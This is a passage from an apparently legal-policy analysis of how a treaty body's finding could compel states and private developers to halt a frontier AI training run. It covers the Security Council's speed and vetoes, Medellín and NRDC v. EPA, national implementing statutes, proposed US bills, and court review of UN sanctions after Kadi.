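| European notice on Iran, 28 August 2025 | Return of sanctions | 30 days | Day 60 |
| IAEA finding on Iran, 24 September 2005 | Resolution 1696 | 310 days | Day 340 |

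Four of these decisions would have come in time to stop at least half of the training run. The Syrian figure makes the Security Council look faster than it was, since the United States and Russia had spent weeks negotiating beforehand. None of the decisions went against a permanent member's own industry.

### The meeting of 23 September 2026

The Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023. The most prominent so far was on 23 September 2026, when France, which held the presidency, invited the heads of three AI companies and Yoshua Bengio of the UN's scientific panel to brief the Council.

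Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned that people "could lose control of the future to AI", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people can align them, monitor them and keep them safe. He asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, quick reporting of AI incidents, and secure channels for governments and technical experts to share warnings of new vulnerabilities.

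Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed three kinds of cooperation. First, states should start with narrow agreements that everyone can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Second, they should build systems for evaluating frontier models and verifying one another's commitments. Third, they should adopt common tests for misuse and loss of control, and notify each other of serious incidents. Much of the first proposal is already law, since a 1972 treaty bans states from developing biological weapons by any means and resolution 1540 requires them to forbid private groups to do so. The second would be more useful for a halt, because a treaty body would need agreed evaluations to make a credible finding that triggers one.

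Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that Bengio told the members that "the dangers are real and imminent" and that none of them could contain the threat alone. He called for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. Like Altman's and Amodei's requests, these measures could all go ahead without Chapter VII.

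The United States rejected the idea of a new institution. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to constrain it with a new global structure. He wanted governments to build their own expertise and share best practices, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*. Kratsios had already said at the 2025 debate that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI, as the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports, and he repeated the point at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

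China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. He also warned against cliques and "digital hegemony", and urged countries to promote open-source models. China does not oppose international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), but that falls short of accepting an order to its own developers. Open-source models would also make a halt harder to enforce, because anyone with enough chips can continue training a published model.

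The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that governments could not leave it to the companies to prevent disaster. He promised to put AI at the centre of the United Kingdom's G20 presidency in 2027 and to seek a single set of global standards. Britain has a veto on the Security Council and wanted a binding rule, but it was taking the subject to the G20, which cannot make one. Given what Kratsios had just said, this was probably realistic.

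### Two vetoes

No Chapter VII order can stop an American or Chinese training run unless the government concerned votes for it or abstains. The Security Council therefore cannot overrule the governments of the developers most likely to reach a capability trigger first. Britain, France and Russia can also use their vetoes to protect other countries. Russia has shielded Syria, Iran and North Korea, and a developer might gain similar protection by moving its data centre to a country that a permanent member is willing to shield.

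An order could still be useful if the United States and China had already agreed. In the Syrian case, two rivals settled the terms, a technical body worked out the details, and the Security Council made them binding on everyone else. The American objection to global governance might not rule this out, since Trump has at least spoken of "joint guardrails" with China. A bilateral treaty would leave developers free to move to a third country. A resolution along the lines of paragraph 2 would prevent that without waiting for the other 191 UN members to ratify a treaty.

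A Security Council resolution could also bind the United States and China to a halt they had agreed between themselves. The United States can leave most treaties by giving notice, but to repeal a Council decision it would need nine votes and no veto from China. A halt with no end date would be among the firmest commitments either government could make, so neither is likely to make it.

The remaining possibility is an order that binds other countries but exempts the United States and China. It would need votes from at least four elected members, who would have to be persuaded that it did more than protect the American and Chinese lead. At the September meeting, Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, listed an imbalance of AI power "between a few countries and the rest of the world" among the greatest dangers.

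If the United States vetoed a halt on day 31, the General Assembly would debate the veto by about day 45, because since 2022 it has held a debate within ten working days of every veto. The Assembly could then recommend a halt, with 75 days of training left.

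## National law that makes a finding bind private developers

A treaty body's order and a Chapter VII resolution bind State A but not its developer, which may lawfully keep training unless State A's own law forbids it. That law can bind the developer if the treaty has direct effect, meaning that national courts apply it to companies as it stands, or if State A passes an implementing law.

### Direct effect

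The Netherlands is about as open to direct effect as any country. Under Articles 93 and 94 of its constitution, treaty provisions and decisions of international institutions bind everyone once published, and prevail over Dutch statutes, if their content is suitable for binding persons. A switch clause would probably fail that test, because "the Party shall ensure" describes what a government must arrange. Drafters who wanted direct effect would have to write something like this:

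> No person may continue a training run after the Council has found that the model has reached the capability trigger.

Even that sentence leaves open who enforces the ban, what the penalty is and who may enter the data centre. In the United Kingdom, no treaty wording could bind developers by itself, because a treaty doesn't change anyone's rights or duties there until Parliament legislates.

Article VI of the US Constitution makes treaties part of "the supreme Law of the Land", and American courts apply some of them directly. But the Supreme Court has made it hard for the decisions of international bodies to take effect in the same way.

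### *Avena* and *Medellín*

José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, took part in the rape and murder of two teenage girls in Houston in 1993, and a Texas court sentenced him to death. A 1963 treaty on consular relations required the police to tell him that he could contact the Mexican consulate, but they did not. Mexico sued the United States at the ICJ over his case and dozens like it. In *Avena*, decided on 31 March 2004, the ICJ held that the United States had breached the treaty in the cases of 51 Mexicans and had to review and reconsider their convictions and sentences.

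The ruling bound the United States, which had accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction over such disputes. Under Article 94 of the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the court's decisions in cases to which it is a party. In 2005 President George W. Bush instructed state courts to give effect to *Avena*. The Texas courts refused because Medellín had raised the point too late under their procedural rules.

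In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled for Texas by six votes to three. Nobody disputed that *Avena* bound the United States internationally, but Chief Justice John Roberts read "undertakes to comply" as a promise that the political branches would act, not as an instruction to judges. He also noted that the Charter's remedy for a state that ignores the ICJ is a complaint to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. If ICJ rulings were automatically American law, he reasoned, the government would lose the option of not complying, which the veto was supposed to protect. Bush's instruction did not bind Texas either, because only Congress can turn a treaty that is not self-executing into domestic law.

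Members of Congress introduced a bill to carry out *Avena*, but it never passed. On 16 July 2008 the ICJ ordered the United States to prevent Medellín's execution while a further case was pending. Texas executed him on 5 August. The following January, the ICJ held that the United States had breached the order.

If State A is the United States, its developer will cite *Medellín* on day 31. "Shall ensure" promises future action at least as much as "undertakes to comply" does, and a presidential order with no statute behind it would face the same objection as Bush's. The Supreme Court left open the possibility that another treaty could give an international body's decisions direct effect, but the Senate often attaches a declaration to prevent this when it approves a treaty. Most American lawyers also think a treaty cannot create a crime without a statute.

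A Security Council resolution would probably not be enforceable in American courts either. In 1976 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to let private citizens use a resolution on Namibia to stop American officials from dealing with South Africa over Namibian sealskins.

### *NRDC v. EPA*

Congress can pass the missing statute, as it did for the Montreal Protocol in the Clean Air Act. *NRDC v. EPA* concerned how far the treaty parties' later decisions become American law under such a statute.

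The dispute was about methyl bromide, a pesticide that strawberry and tomato growers inject into soil. In 1997 the parties adjusted the protocol so that developed countries had to stop making and using it by 2005, except for uses that the parties agreed were "critical". In March 2004 they allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes for critical uses, of which 7,659 could be newly produced and the rest had to come from stocks. In their decisions, the parties also asked each country to take its stocks into account and to keep critical uses to a minimum. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then authorised all 7,659 tonnes of new production, although the national stockpile seems to have been at least as large as the whole allowance. The Natural Resources Defense Council, a campaign group, sued the agency, arguing that it had violated the parties' decisions and therefore American law.

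The appeals court in Washington rejected the claim in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). Judge Randolph held that the decisions were not "law" under the Clean Air Act and that federal courts could not enforce them. The protocol set no conditions on critical uses, so the parties were filling a gap in the treaty rather than interpreting it. He compared this to a treaty with Germany and France to save fuel, after which officials from the three countries agree on a speed limit of 45 miles an hour. He thought no one would suppose that American drivers then had to slow down. If the decisions were law, Congress would have handed lawmaking to a foreign body or let it amend a treaty without the Senate. He preferred to treat them as political commitments that governments enforce against one another through negotiation.

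The court did not have to rule on formal adjustments to the protocol, because both sides agreed that the methyl bromide decisions were not adjustments. Randolph noted that Congress had defined the protocol to include "adjustments adopted by the Parties", so an adjustment has a statutory basis that those decisions lacked. His constitutional concern would remain, because an adjustment also bypasses the Senate. Judge Harry Edwards concurred on narrower grounds, stressing that the protocol contained only an "agreement to agree". He left open whether the United States must obey an international tribunal whose judgments it has promised to accept. *Medellín* settled most of that question two years later.

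A trigger finding would have a stronger legal footing than the methyl bromide decisions if the statute named it. State A's law could define the agreement to include "trigger findings made by the Council", much as Congress did for adjustments. Without that wording, the developer could argue that the finding was just another side agreement.

Congress can also limit its consent to a treaty's terms as they stood on a particular date. When it added the methyl bromide phase-out to the Clean Air Act in 1998, it barred the EPA from imposing a phase-out stricter than the Montreal Protocol's schedule "as in effect on October 21, 1998". If the parties had later agreed to an earlier deadline, it would have bound the United States but not American companies.

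### Delegating abroad

American courts apply the nondelegation doctrine, which limits how far Congress may hand its lawmaking power to others. Critics want judges to apply it more strictly when the recipient is foreign. They argue that voters can punish a president whose agency makes a bad rule but have almost no influence over an international council. A related objection is that the Constitution prescribes how officials who exercise significant power under American law must be appointed, and members of a treaty body aren't appointed that way.

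*International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation*, an unsigned 2012 note in the Harvard Law Review, replies that international delegations deserve the same treatment as domestic ones. Domestically, Congress only has to give an "intelligible principle" to guide whoever receives the power. The Supreme Court struck down two statutes for lacking one in 1935 but none since, and it has upheld instructions as loose as regulating in the "public interest". The note argues that many international delegations are much narrower than that, and that stricter review would do harm because countries sometimes cannot settle every detail in advance and must delegate to reach any agreement. According to the note, the court in *NRDC v. EPA* ignored clear wording in both the protocol and the statute.

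The reply is persuasive that the delegation is narrow, and delegating only a trigger finding could be narrower than most delegations. Since 1813 the Supreme Court has let Congress pass laws that take effect when somebody establishes a fact. A statute that stops a training run once a model passes a published test fits this pattern, but a power to act on any "worrisome" ability does not. The note is less convincing on accountability, because the treaty body, unlike a federal agency, would not answer to a president if it misused a loose mandate.

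Giving a national official the final decision would help with this. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld, by six votes to three, a telephone subsidy scheme in which a private company calculates the figures, partly because a federal commission can reject them. State A's statute could similarly require a minister to confirm each finding before it takes effect. Giving the minister more freedom to refuse would make the statute easier to defend in court, but it would also reduce the international finding's effect.

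### American statutes already in force

The UN Participation Act of 1945 is the obvious US law for carrying out a Security Council order. Section 5 lets the president regulate or prohibit economic relations and communications between foreign countries and the United States when the Council decides on measures under Article 41 of the Charter. This power suits an embargo much better than a halt to training, because an American company that trains its model in Texas on chips it already owns has no obvious foreign economic relations to prohibit. The section also refers to "property subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", which the government could rely on, but that would stretch a law written for trade. The Act gives no legal force to a trigger finding that the Security Council has not acted on.

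Congress can also override the result. The United States applied the UN embargo on Rhodesia under this Act until 1971, when Congress passed an amendment that let American companies import Rhodesian chrome again. A federal appeals court acknowledged that this broke a treaty obligation but held that Congress was entitled to do it. Congress restored the ban in 1977.

Export controls can restrict the supplies for a training run more easily than the run itself. Under a 2018 statute, the Commerce Department can require licences to send chips, software and technical data abroad, or to pass controlled technology to foreign nationals inside the United States, and it can set conditions on how the buyer uses the goods. The department could therefore stop State A's developer from sending the model version saved on day 30 to a foreign subsidiary, but not from training it further at home. Bills in Congress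 would extend these controls. One of them, the Senate's bipartisan *Artificial Intelligence Oversight of Verified Exports* bill, would require licences to export certain chips, but it would not restrict domestic training either.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is worded much more broadly. Among other things, it lets the president "prevent or prohibit" transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. He must first declare an emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from outside the United States. Donald Trump used the Act to impose tariffs on most of the world. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, by six votes to three, that the power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. Three of the six justices in the majority added that such a large power needs clear authorisation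 from Congress.

A halt order has one advantage over the tariffs because it is a prohibition, which the Act mentions. The difficulty is establishing the foreign element. If State A's developer trains on chips that belong to a foreign company, the president could argue that this element is present. If everything is American and the danger comes from the model itself, the president would be claiming a new power over a domestic industry, and the judges have just refused to find one in the same statute.

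The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 is a better model, since Congress wrote it to apply one treaty's duties to private factories and laboratories. The Act makes it a crime for any person to develop, produce or possess a chemical weapon, with penalties of up to life imprisonment, or death if the crime kills someone. It also applies to Americans abroad. Companies must file reports, and officials can seek a warrant when an owner refuses to admit the international inspectors.

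The Act also has faults that an AI statute should avoid. Congress passed it about 18 months after the convention began to bind the United States, and until then the country could not fully perform its duties. The Act lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and it forbids sending samples to foreign laboratories for analysis, but the convention contains neither exception. In 2014 the Supreme Court declined to apply the Act to a woman who had smeared chemicals on a rival's door handle, because Congress had not clearly meant to reach such local crimes. A developer would look for similar vagueness in an AI statute, though frontier training is hardly a local crime.

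### Bills in Washington

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, one of several new proposals that deal directly with frontier AI, on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban systems that outperform people in most domains or that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. It would also pause work on any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The pause would start at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set rules. Developers would then need a charter from the department.

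If State A's run was large enough, it would therefore stop on the day the Sanders bill became law, with or without a trigger finding. The later charters could matter more for international findings, because a charter could provide that it lapses when a treaty body makes a trigger finding. According to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the department would monitor models at every stage of their life and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. The bill directs the United States to seek international agreements, but the department would make its own judgments about particular models.

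The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in the autumn takes nearly the opposite approach. The government could prohibit the release or use of a model only if it posed an imminent threat of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The judge would also have to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complains that the draft does not require the judge to weigh the harm of not restricting the model (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*).

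Under this draft, a finding on day 30 would be one piece of evidence in a lawsuit. The court would owe no deference to American evaluators, so it would be very unlikely to defer to a foreign council. Imminence would also be hard to prove, because on day 30 the model is still inside the developer's data centre and nobody outside can use it. A power over release and use may not extend to training, so the developer might finish the training run before the judge decided whether it could sell the model. The draft does protect companies from a government that wants to punish them for other reasons, which is important for Anthropic. An independent judge could give that protection after a short compulsory halt instead of before one.

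Neither text is close to becoming law. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the Sanders bill "faces long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, and Hashim report that Anthropic had shared its draft with only a few congressional offices and said after the criticism that it would revise the wording on overriding state laws.

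The FRONTIER Act has more support. Representatives from both parties proposed it on 23 July, and it would require independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments from the largest developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In late August, after the Hugging Face breach, one Democrat wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add rules on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Any bill not passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

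### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union already has a general law on frontier models. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability on the market, or withdraw or recall it. A provider that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to use these powers since August 2026.

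The EU AI Act mostly does not reach training. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model is put on the market, and the model in training on day 30 has not been put on the market. The Commission might have a case if the developer were training a new version of a model it already sold in Europe, because the duty to reduce risks covers models on the market and the Commission expects providers to manage those risks over a model's whole life. Otherwise, the Commission could only warn that it would keep the finished model out of the EU. That would weaken the incentive to finish the run, but not for a developer that plans to use the model internally or sell it elsewhere.

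The AI Act also has a small-scale version of a trigger finding. A panel of independent scientists can send the Commission a "qualified alert" that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The alert lets the Commission begin an evaluation but does not oblige it to restrict anything.

To carry out a Security Council order, the EU's member states first adopt a joint foreign policy decision, which must be unanimous. They then pass a regulation under Article 215 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, and the regulation directly binds companies in all 27 countries. Article 215 covers economic relations with foreign countries and measures against particular persons or groups. A regulation could name State A's developer, but the article is poorly suited to a general halt to training inside the EU. National laws would probably have to impose that halt.

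Britain's route is wider because the United Nations Act 1946 is not confined to foreign trade. Under the Act, the government can carry out any measure the Security Council requires under Article 41 by making an Order in Council, a form of legislation that does not need a vote in Parliament first. That power seems to cover a halt to domestic training. Ministers now use a 2018 statute for most sanctions, and judges have struck down orders under the 1946 Act that went further than the Council required. The government could not use the 1946 Act to carry out a trigger finding from a treaty body alone, so Parliament would need to legislate for it.

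### China

China's constitution does not settle whether treaties apply directly, so that depends on the individual statute. Article 35 of the 2023 Foreign Relations Law sets a general rule for binding sanctions resolutions that the Security Council adopts under Chapter VII. The foreign ministry publishes them, ministries and provincial governments carry them out, and everyone in China must obey them. The rule would cover a Security Council order to halt AI training if the government chose to treat it as a sanctions resolution.

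China's main rules on generative AI, issued in 2023, apply to services offered to the public. They let regulators order a provider to suspend its service, but they don't cover developers that only do research and offer nothing to the public. As written, Chinese law therefore leaves much the same gap as European law does before a model is released.

Chinese officials can move quickly without a specific rule. The ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York on 30 June 2021, apparently against the wishes of the internet regulator. On 2 July the regulator stopped Didi from taking new users, and on 4 July it ordered app stores to remove the company's app. An AI company that received a similar order on day 31 would probably stop by the evening. But officials would act this quickly only if the leadership wanted a halt. A foreign government could not point to a Chinese statute that obliges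 officials to act on a finding they dislike, and Chinese courts do not overrule the leadership on such matters.

### A standing law or a fresh order

State A could pass a law in advance that gives effect to every future trigger finding, or it could decide what to do each time. A standing law might read:

> The Minister shall publish a trigger finding within 24 hours after it is made, unless it is not authentic or concerns a capability trigger not listed in this Act. From publication, no person may continue the training run named in the finding or supply computing power to that run.

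Under this law, if a finding is made on day 30, the developer must stop training by day 31. The minister checks only two things, so there is little to debate. A minister who refuses to publish breaches national law, and someone can ask a judge to compel publication.

Without it, the government must look for an existing power on day 31. In most of the countries above, it would find only powers over trade or finished products, so it would need a new statute. Legislatures can act quickly in an emergency. Britain's Coronavirus Act became law six days after ministers introduced it in March 2020, and President Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Those delays would put State A's halt on day 36 or day 75. But the bill to carry out *Avena* never passed, and a government that wants its developer to finish training can let it do so by not legislating.

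The EU's record on sanctions shows how much preparation matters. The Security Council first imposed sanctions on North Korea on 14 October 2006, and the EU adopted its main regulation 164 days later, on 27 March 2007. That delay was longer than State A's whole run. When the UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025, the EU reinstated its own two days later, because it had a month's warning and the old texts to work from.

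State A's standing law should forbid the training itself, as the clause above does, rather than instruct an agency to write a rule, because rulemaking can delay the ban. In 1990 Congress required the EPA to speed up its phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals whenever the parties to the Montreal Protocol sped up theirs. The parties did so in November 1992, but the EPA followed the usual procedure for making regulations and did not publish its rule until December 1993.

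Deciding afresh on each finding lets the legislature see the evidence before it acts. A standing law commits it to act on findings about models that nobody has built yet, from a body that may turn out to be careless or biased. Listing the triggers in the Act limits this risk, but the legislature must then vote again whenever the treaty adds a trigger. For a training run that may have only 90 days left, the standing law is clearly better, and the legislature can still repeal the law if it regrets passing it.

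**Compensation.** If a developer rents 100,000 chips at an assumed $3 an hour each, a 60-day halt would cost it $432 million, less whatever it earns by using the chips for other work. American law would not necessarily require the government to compensate it. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a "taking" of the owners' property, and a developer whose model can design pathogens would attract less sympathy than people who wanted to build a house. Under China's State Compensation Law, a company unlawfully ordered to suspend business can recover only its necessary running costs.

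A standing law can settle compensation in advance, whereas under a fresh order the developer and the government would argue about money and the halt at the same time. The law could provide no compensation for a correct finding but require State A to reimburse developers for the cost of idle chips if a reviewing body later overturns the finding. Developers would then have less reason to fight on day 31, though State A would have a financial reason to want the finding upheld. The 1998 chemical weapons statute already lets owners claim compensation in federal court if international inspectors take their property.

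Suppose a developer has its offices in State A but trains on rented computers in State B. State A may forbid its own companies to train abroad. If State A is the United States, the statute must make clear that it applies abroad, because American courts presume that statutes apply only within the country. A foreign subsidiary is harder to regulate because it is legally a company of State B. In 2012 Congress extended its Iran sanctions to foreign companies that Americans own or control, and an AI law could do the same.

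State B can act more directly by ordering the data centre's owner to cut off the computing power. The model clause's ban on supplying computing power covers this, and it would also apply to a foreign developer that rents chips in State A. If only State A has a standing law, the developer could face a prohibition at home while the chips kept running in State B, whose parliament was still discussing one. An export licence for those chips might require the owner to switch them off after a trigger finding. A new order on day 31 could not easily add this condition to chips exported years earlier.

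A government needs no implementing law to stop a training run by its own military, since the defence minister can order a halt. But it may not want to, and other states may never learn that the run exists. National laws tend to exempt military projects, and the EU's AI Act likewise excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If State A's standing law had the same exclusion, its developer could seek a defence contract on day 31 and continue the run under the ministry's name.

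A law can prevent that escape by applying to any run that a private company began, whoever becomes the customer later. If the ministry started a secret project itself, the treaty can still prohibit it, and State A would then be in breach. But a court in State A is unlikely to stop a classified programme that the government wants to continue, and any new order would come from that same government.

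## Court review of binding international decisions after Kadi

A developer can challenge in court a national law that stops its training. Judges in State A cannot cancel a Security Council resolution or a treaty body's order, but they can strike down the national measure that carries it out, and the developer could then lawfully resume training. The closest precedents are lawsuits by several of the people and organisations named in UN terrorism sanctions, which the Security Council imposes under Chapter VII.

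### The Kadi case

In October 2001, a UN Security Council committee added Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, to its list of people linked to Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda or the Taliban. Every UN member then had to freeze his funds. The European Community, the EU's predecessor, did so by adding his name to a regulation that bound banks in all its member states. Nobody told Kadi what the evidence against him was, and he had no hearing.

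Kadi and Al Barakaat, a foundation in Sweden on the same list, each asked the European courts to annul the regulation. The lower court rejected both claims on 21 September 2005. It reasoned that the member states had to obey the Security Council and that the UN Charter prevailed over European law, so judges could not normally review a regulation that merely carried out a resolution. It made an exception for *jus cogens*, the few rules of international law that no state may set aside, such as the ban on torture, but found no breach.

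On 3 September 2008 the European Court of Justice (ECJ) overturned that judgment. According to the ECJ's *The Court Annuls the Council Regulation* (2008), the resolution and the regulation were separate legal acts, so the court did not need to review the resolution. The regulation was a European act and had to respect fundamental rights, even if its only purpose was to carry out a UN decision. The court added that annulling the regulation would not challenge the resolution's primacy in international law. That is true, but member states would still have broken their UN obligations if they had released the money.

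The ECJ found that the authorities had breached three of Kadi's rights. They violated his right to be heard by never telling him the evidence against him, even after the freeze. Without that evidence he could not argue his case before a judge, which violated his right to effective judicial review. They also restricted his right to property without giving him any chance to put his case to them. The court accepted that a freeze might be justified in principle, and that the authorities did not have to warn or hear Kadi beforehand, since he could have moved the money.

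The court also left the freeze in place for up to three months. It feared that Kadi and Al Barakaat would move their funds out of reach before the authorities could correct the procedure, and it noted that the freeze might still be justified.

The European Commission obtained a short summary of reasons from the UN committee, sent it to Kadi, considered his comments and put him back on the list on 28 November 2008, five days before the deadline. Kadi sued again, and the lower court annulled the new listing in 2010. The ECJ upheld that result on 18 July 2013. It held that judges must check whether at least one of the stated reasons has a solid enough factual basis to support the listing. The Commission had only the UN's summary, with no information or evidence to support the allegations, which Kadi had denied in detail.

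By then the UN committee had removed Kadi from its list, in October 2012, and the EU had followed within days. His European funds had stayed frozen for 11 years, and neither of his court victories had released them.

### How other courts dealt with the same problem

Canada's Federal Court avoided the conflict by reading the UN measure narrowly. Abousfian Abdelrazik, a Canadian citizen on the UN list, was stranded in Sudan and had lived in the Canadian embassy in Khartoum for more than a year. Canada refused him a passport, partly because of the UN travel ban. In June 2009 Justice Russel Zinn pointed out that the ban expressly allows people to enter their own country, and held that it did not stop Abdelrazik from travelling through other countries to get there. He found that Canada had violated Abdelrazik's constitutional right to return, and Abdelrazik was home within the month. Zinn sharply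 criticised the listing procedure but did not have to set aside any UN obligation.

In *Ahmed v. HM Treasury*, decided in January 2010, the UK Supreme Court considered whether ministers could act without a vote in Parliament. It struck down two sets of asset freezes made under the United Nations Act 1946. One let the Treasury freeze the assets of anyone it reasonably suspected of involvement in terrorism, which went further than the Security Council required. The other gave effect to the UN list and left listed people without an effective remedy in court. The judges held that the Act's general words did not authorise ministers to override such a basic right.

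The Treasury asked the court to suspend its judgment, as the ECJ had suspended its own in Kadi's case, but the court refused. Parliament retroactively restored the Treasury's own freezes on 10 February, two weeks after the judgment. The European regulation still covered people on the UN list. *Ahmed* left Parliament free to pass the same measures openly, whereas no national parliament could have overruled the ECJ on European fundamental rights.

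The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against 46 states, has looked for discretion that states have in carrying out the UN's orders. Youssef Nada, an elderly businessman on the UN sanctions list, lived in Campione d'Italia, an Italian enclave of about 1.6 square kilometres surrounded by Switzerland. Switzerland applied the travel ban so strictly that he could barely leave for about six years. In 2012 the court held unanimously that Switzerland had violated his right to private and family life and his right to a remedy. Switzerland had not done enough to adapt the ban to his situation, and had taken more than four years to tell the UN committee that Swiss investigators had cleared him.

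The European Court of Human Rights went further in *Al-Dulimi* (2016). A Security Council resolution required states to seize the assets of listed people and companies and transfer them to a fund for Iraq. The list included Khalaf Al-Dulimi, whom the UN described as a finance chief for Saddam Hussein's intelligence service, and his company, Montana Management. The resolution seemed to leave Switzerland no choice, but the court held, by 15 votes to two, that judges should presume the Council does not intend states to violate human rights. Since the resolution did not clearly exclude court review, the Swiss courts should have checked that the listing was not arbitrary before enforcing it.

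Checking for arbitrariness is much less demanding than the ECJ's search for a solid factual basis. American courts are even more deferential. In March 2012, between two of Kadi's victories in Luxembourg, a federal judge in Washington upheld a separate American freeze on his assets after studying classified evidence that Kadi could not see. The US Treasury removed him from its list in 2014.

If a halt order reached several countries on day 30, whether it survived could also depend on where the developer sued. An EU judge would probably want to see the evidence that the model had reached the capability trigger. A Swiss judge might only ask whether the finding was arbitrary. A British judge would first check whether a statute authorized the order, so the standing law that State A should pass anyway would remove the problem in *Ahmed*. The Security Council could try to block review by stating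 that no court may examine its order, but this would probably fail in the EU, because in *Kadi* the ECJ reviewed the European measure instead of the resolution.

### The Ombudsperson

When the Security Council listed Kadi, anyone who wanted to come off the list needed a government to take up the case, and any committee member could block the removal. In 2006, the Council set up an office to receive removal requests. In December 2009, 15 months after the first ECJ judgment, it created an independent Ombudsperson for the al-Qaeda list, which now also covers Islamic State.

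The Ombudsperson gathers information from governments, interviews the listed person and recommends to the committee whether to keep the name. Since 2011, according to a United Nations notice, a recommendation to remove a name takes effect after a fixed period unless all 15 committee members agree to keep the listing or the committee refers the matter to the Security Council. Before then, a name stayed on the list if members disagreed about removing it. Up to 2024 the committee had never overturned a recommendation, according to the United Nations.

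By March 2025 the UN Office of the Ombudsperson had accepted 112 removal requests and completed 105. Its *Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur* (2025) records that the committee granted 72 of these, or 69 per cent, and refused 33. The granted requests removed 67 people and 28 organisations from the list. The rate was higher in August 2018, when the committee had granted 57 of 74 requests, or 77 per cent, according to the office's *Letter dated 8 August 2018 from the Ombudsperson* (2018). Between those dates the committee granted only 15 of 31, possibly because the strongest cases came first.

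The figures show that independent review often changed the outcome, so the courts' objections are hard to dismiss as a formality. A removal does not prove that the original listing was wrong, because the Ombudsperson asks whether the listing is justified today, and some people have cut their ties with terrorism since they were listed. People with hopeless cases may also never apply.

In the two cases the UN Office of the Ombudsperson completed between March and September 2024, seven states did not answer its requests, and some of the states that had proposed listings stated a position but sent no evidence, according to its *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024). The office has 22 arrangements with governments for access to classified information, but these do not oblige a state to share everything it has.

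The office is also fragile. The post was vacant for months in 2017 and 2018. Richard Malanjum, who held it in 2025, had pressed for more independence and resigned with effect from October of that year. A shortage of UN money had meanwhile delayed one interview, so the committee extended that stage by two months. The office's mandate runs only until June 2027, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2734*. The dispute over the Iran sanctions has kept the sanctions committees working at a minimal level in 2026, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

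People on the UN's other sanctions lists cannot use the Ombudsperson. *Enhancing the legitimacy of UN Security Council sanctions* (Biersteker and van den Herik, 2026) says they make up the majority of those under individual UN sanctions, and argues that their lack of access continues to damage the Security Council's legitimacy. In 2024 the Council unanimously approved a more transparent procedure for them (Asharq Al-Awsat, *UN Approves More Transparent Procedures*), but it did not give them an Ombudsperson with the same powers.

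This procedure would be much too slow for an AI developer. The rules provide four months for gathering information and two for talking to the applicant, and both stages can run longer. If State A's developer applied on day 31, it could expect a recommendation after about day 213.

### Did the rulings strengthen or weaken the sanctions?

Defenders of the courts argue that a fair decision is easier to enforce, because banks and ministers carry out an order more willingly if an independent person has checked it, and courts have less reason to strike it down. In their view, the ECJ helped the Security Council, because the sanctions had become hard to defend and the Council would not have created the Ombudsperson without pressure. The timing supports this, although a group of governments had been lobbying for similar reforms since before 2008.

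Critics reply that a UN sanction works only if everyone applies it, and that if each court tests it against its own constitution, money will flow to whichever country has the strictest judges. *Joined Cases C-402/05P and C-415/05P*, a 2009 commentary, reads the judgment as putting Europe's basic rights above every international obligation, including Security Council resolutions. A court in a less liberal state could use the same argument to protect a friend of its government. The reforms did not win the Security Council much deference. In 2013 the ECJ noted that even the Ombudsperson did not guarantee effective judicial protection, and it reviewed the evidence itself.

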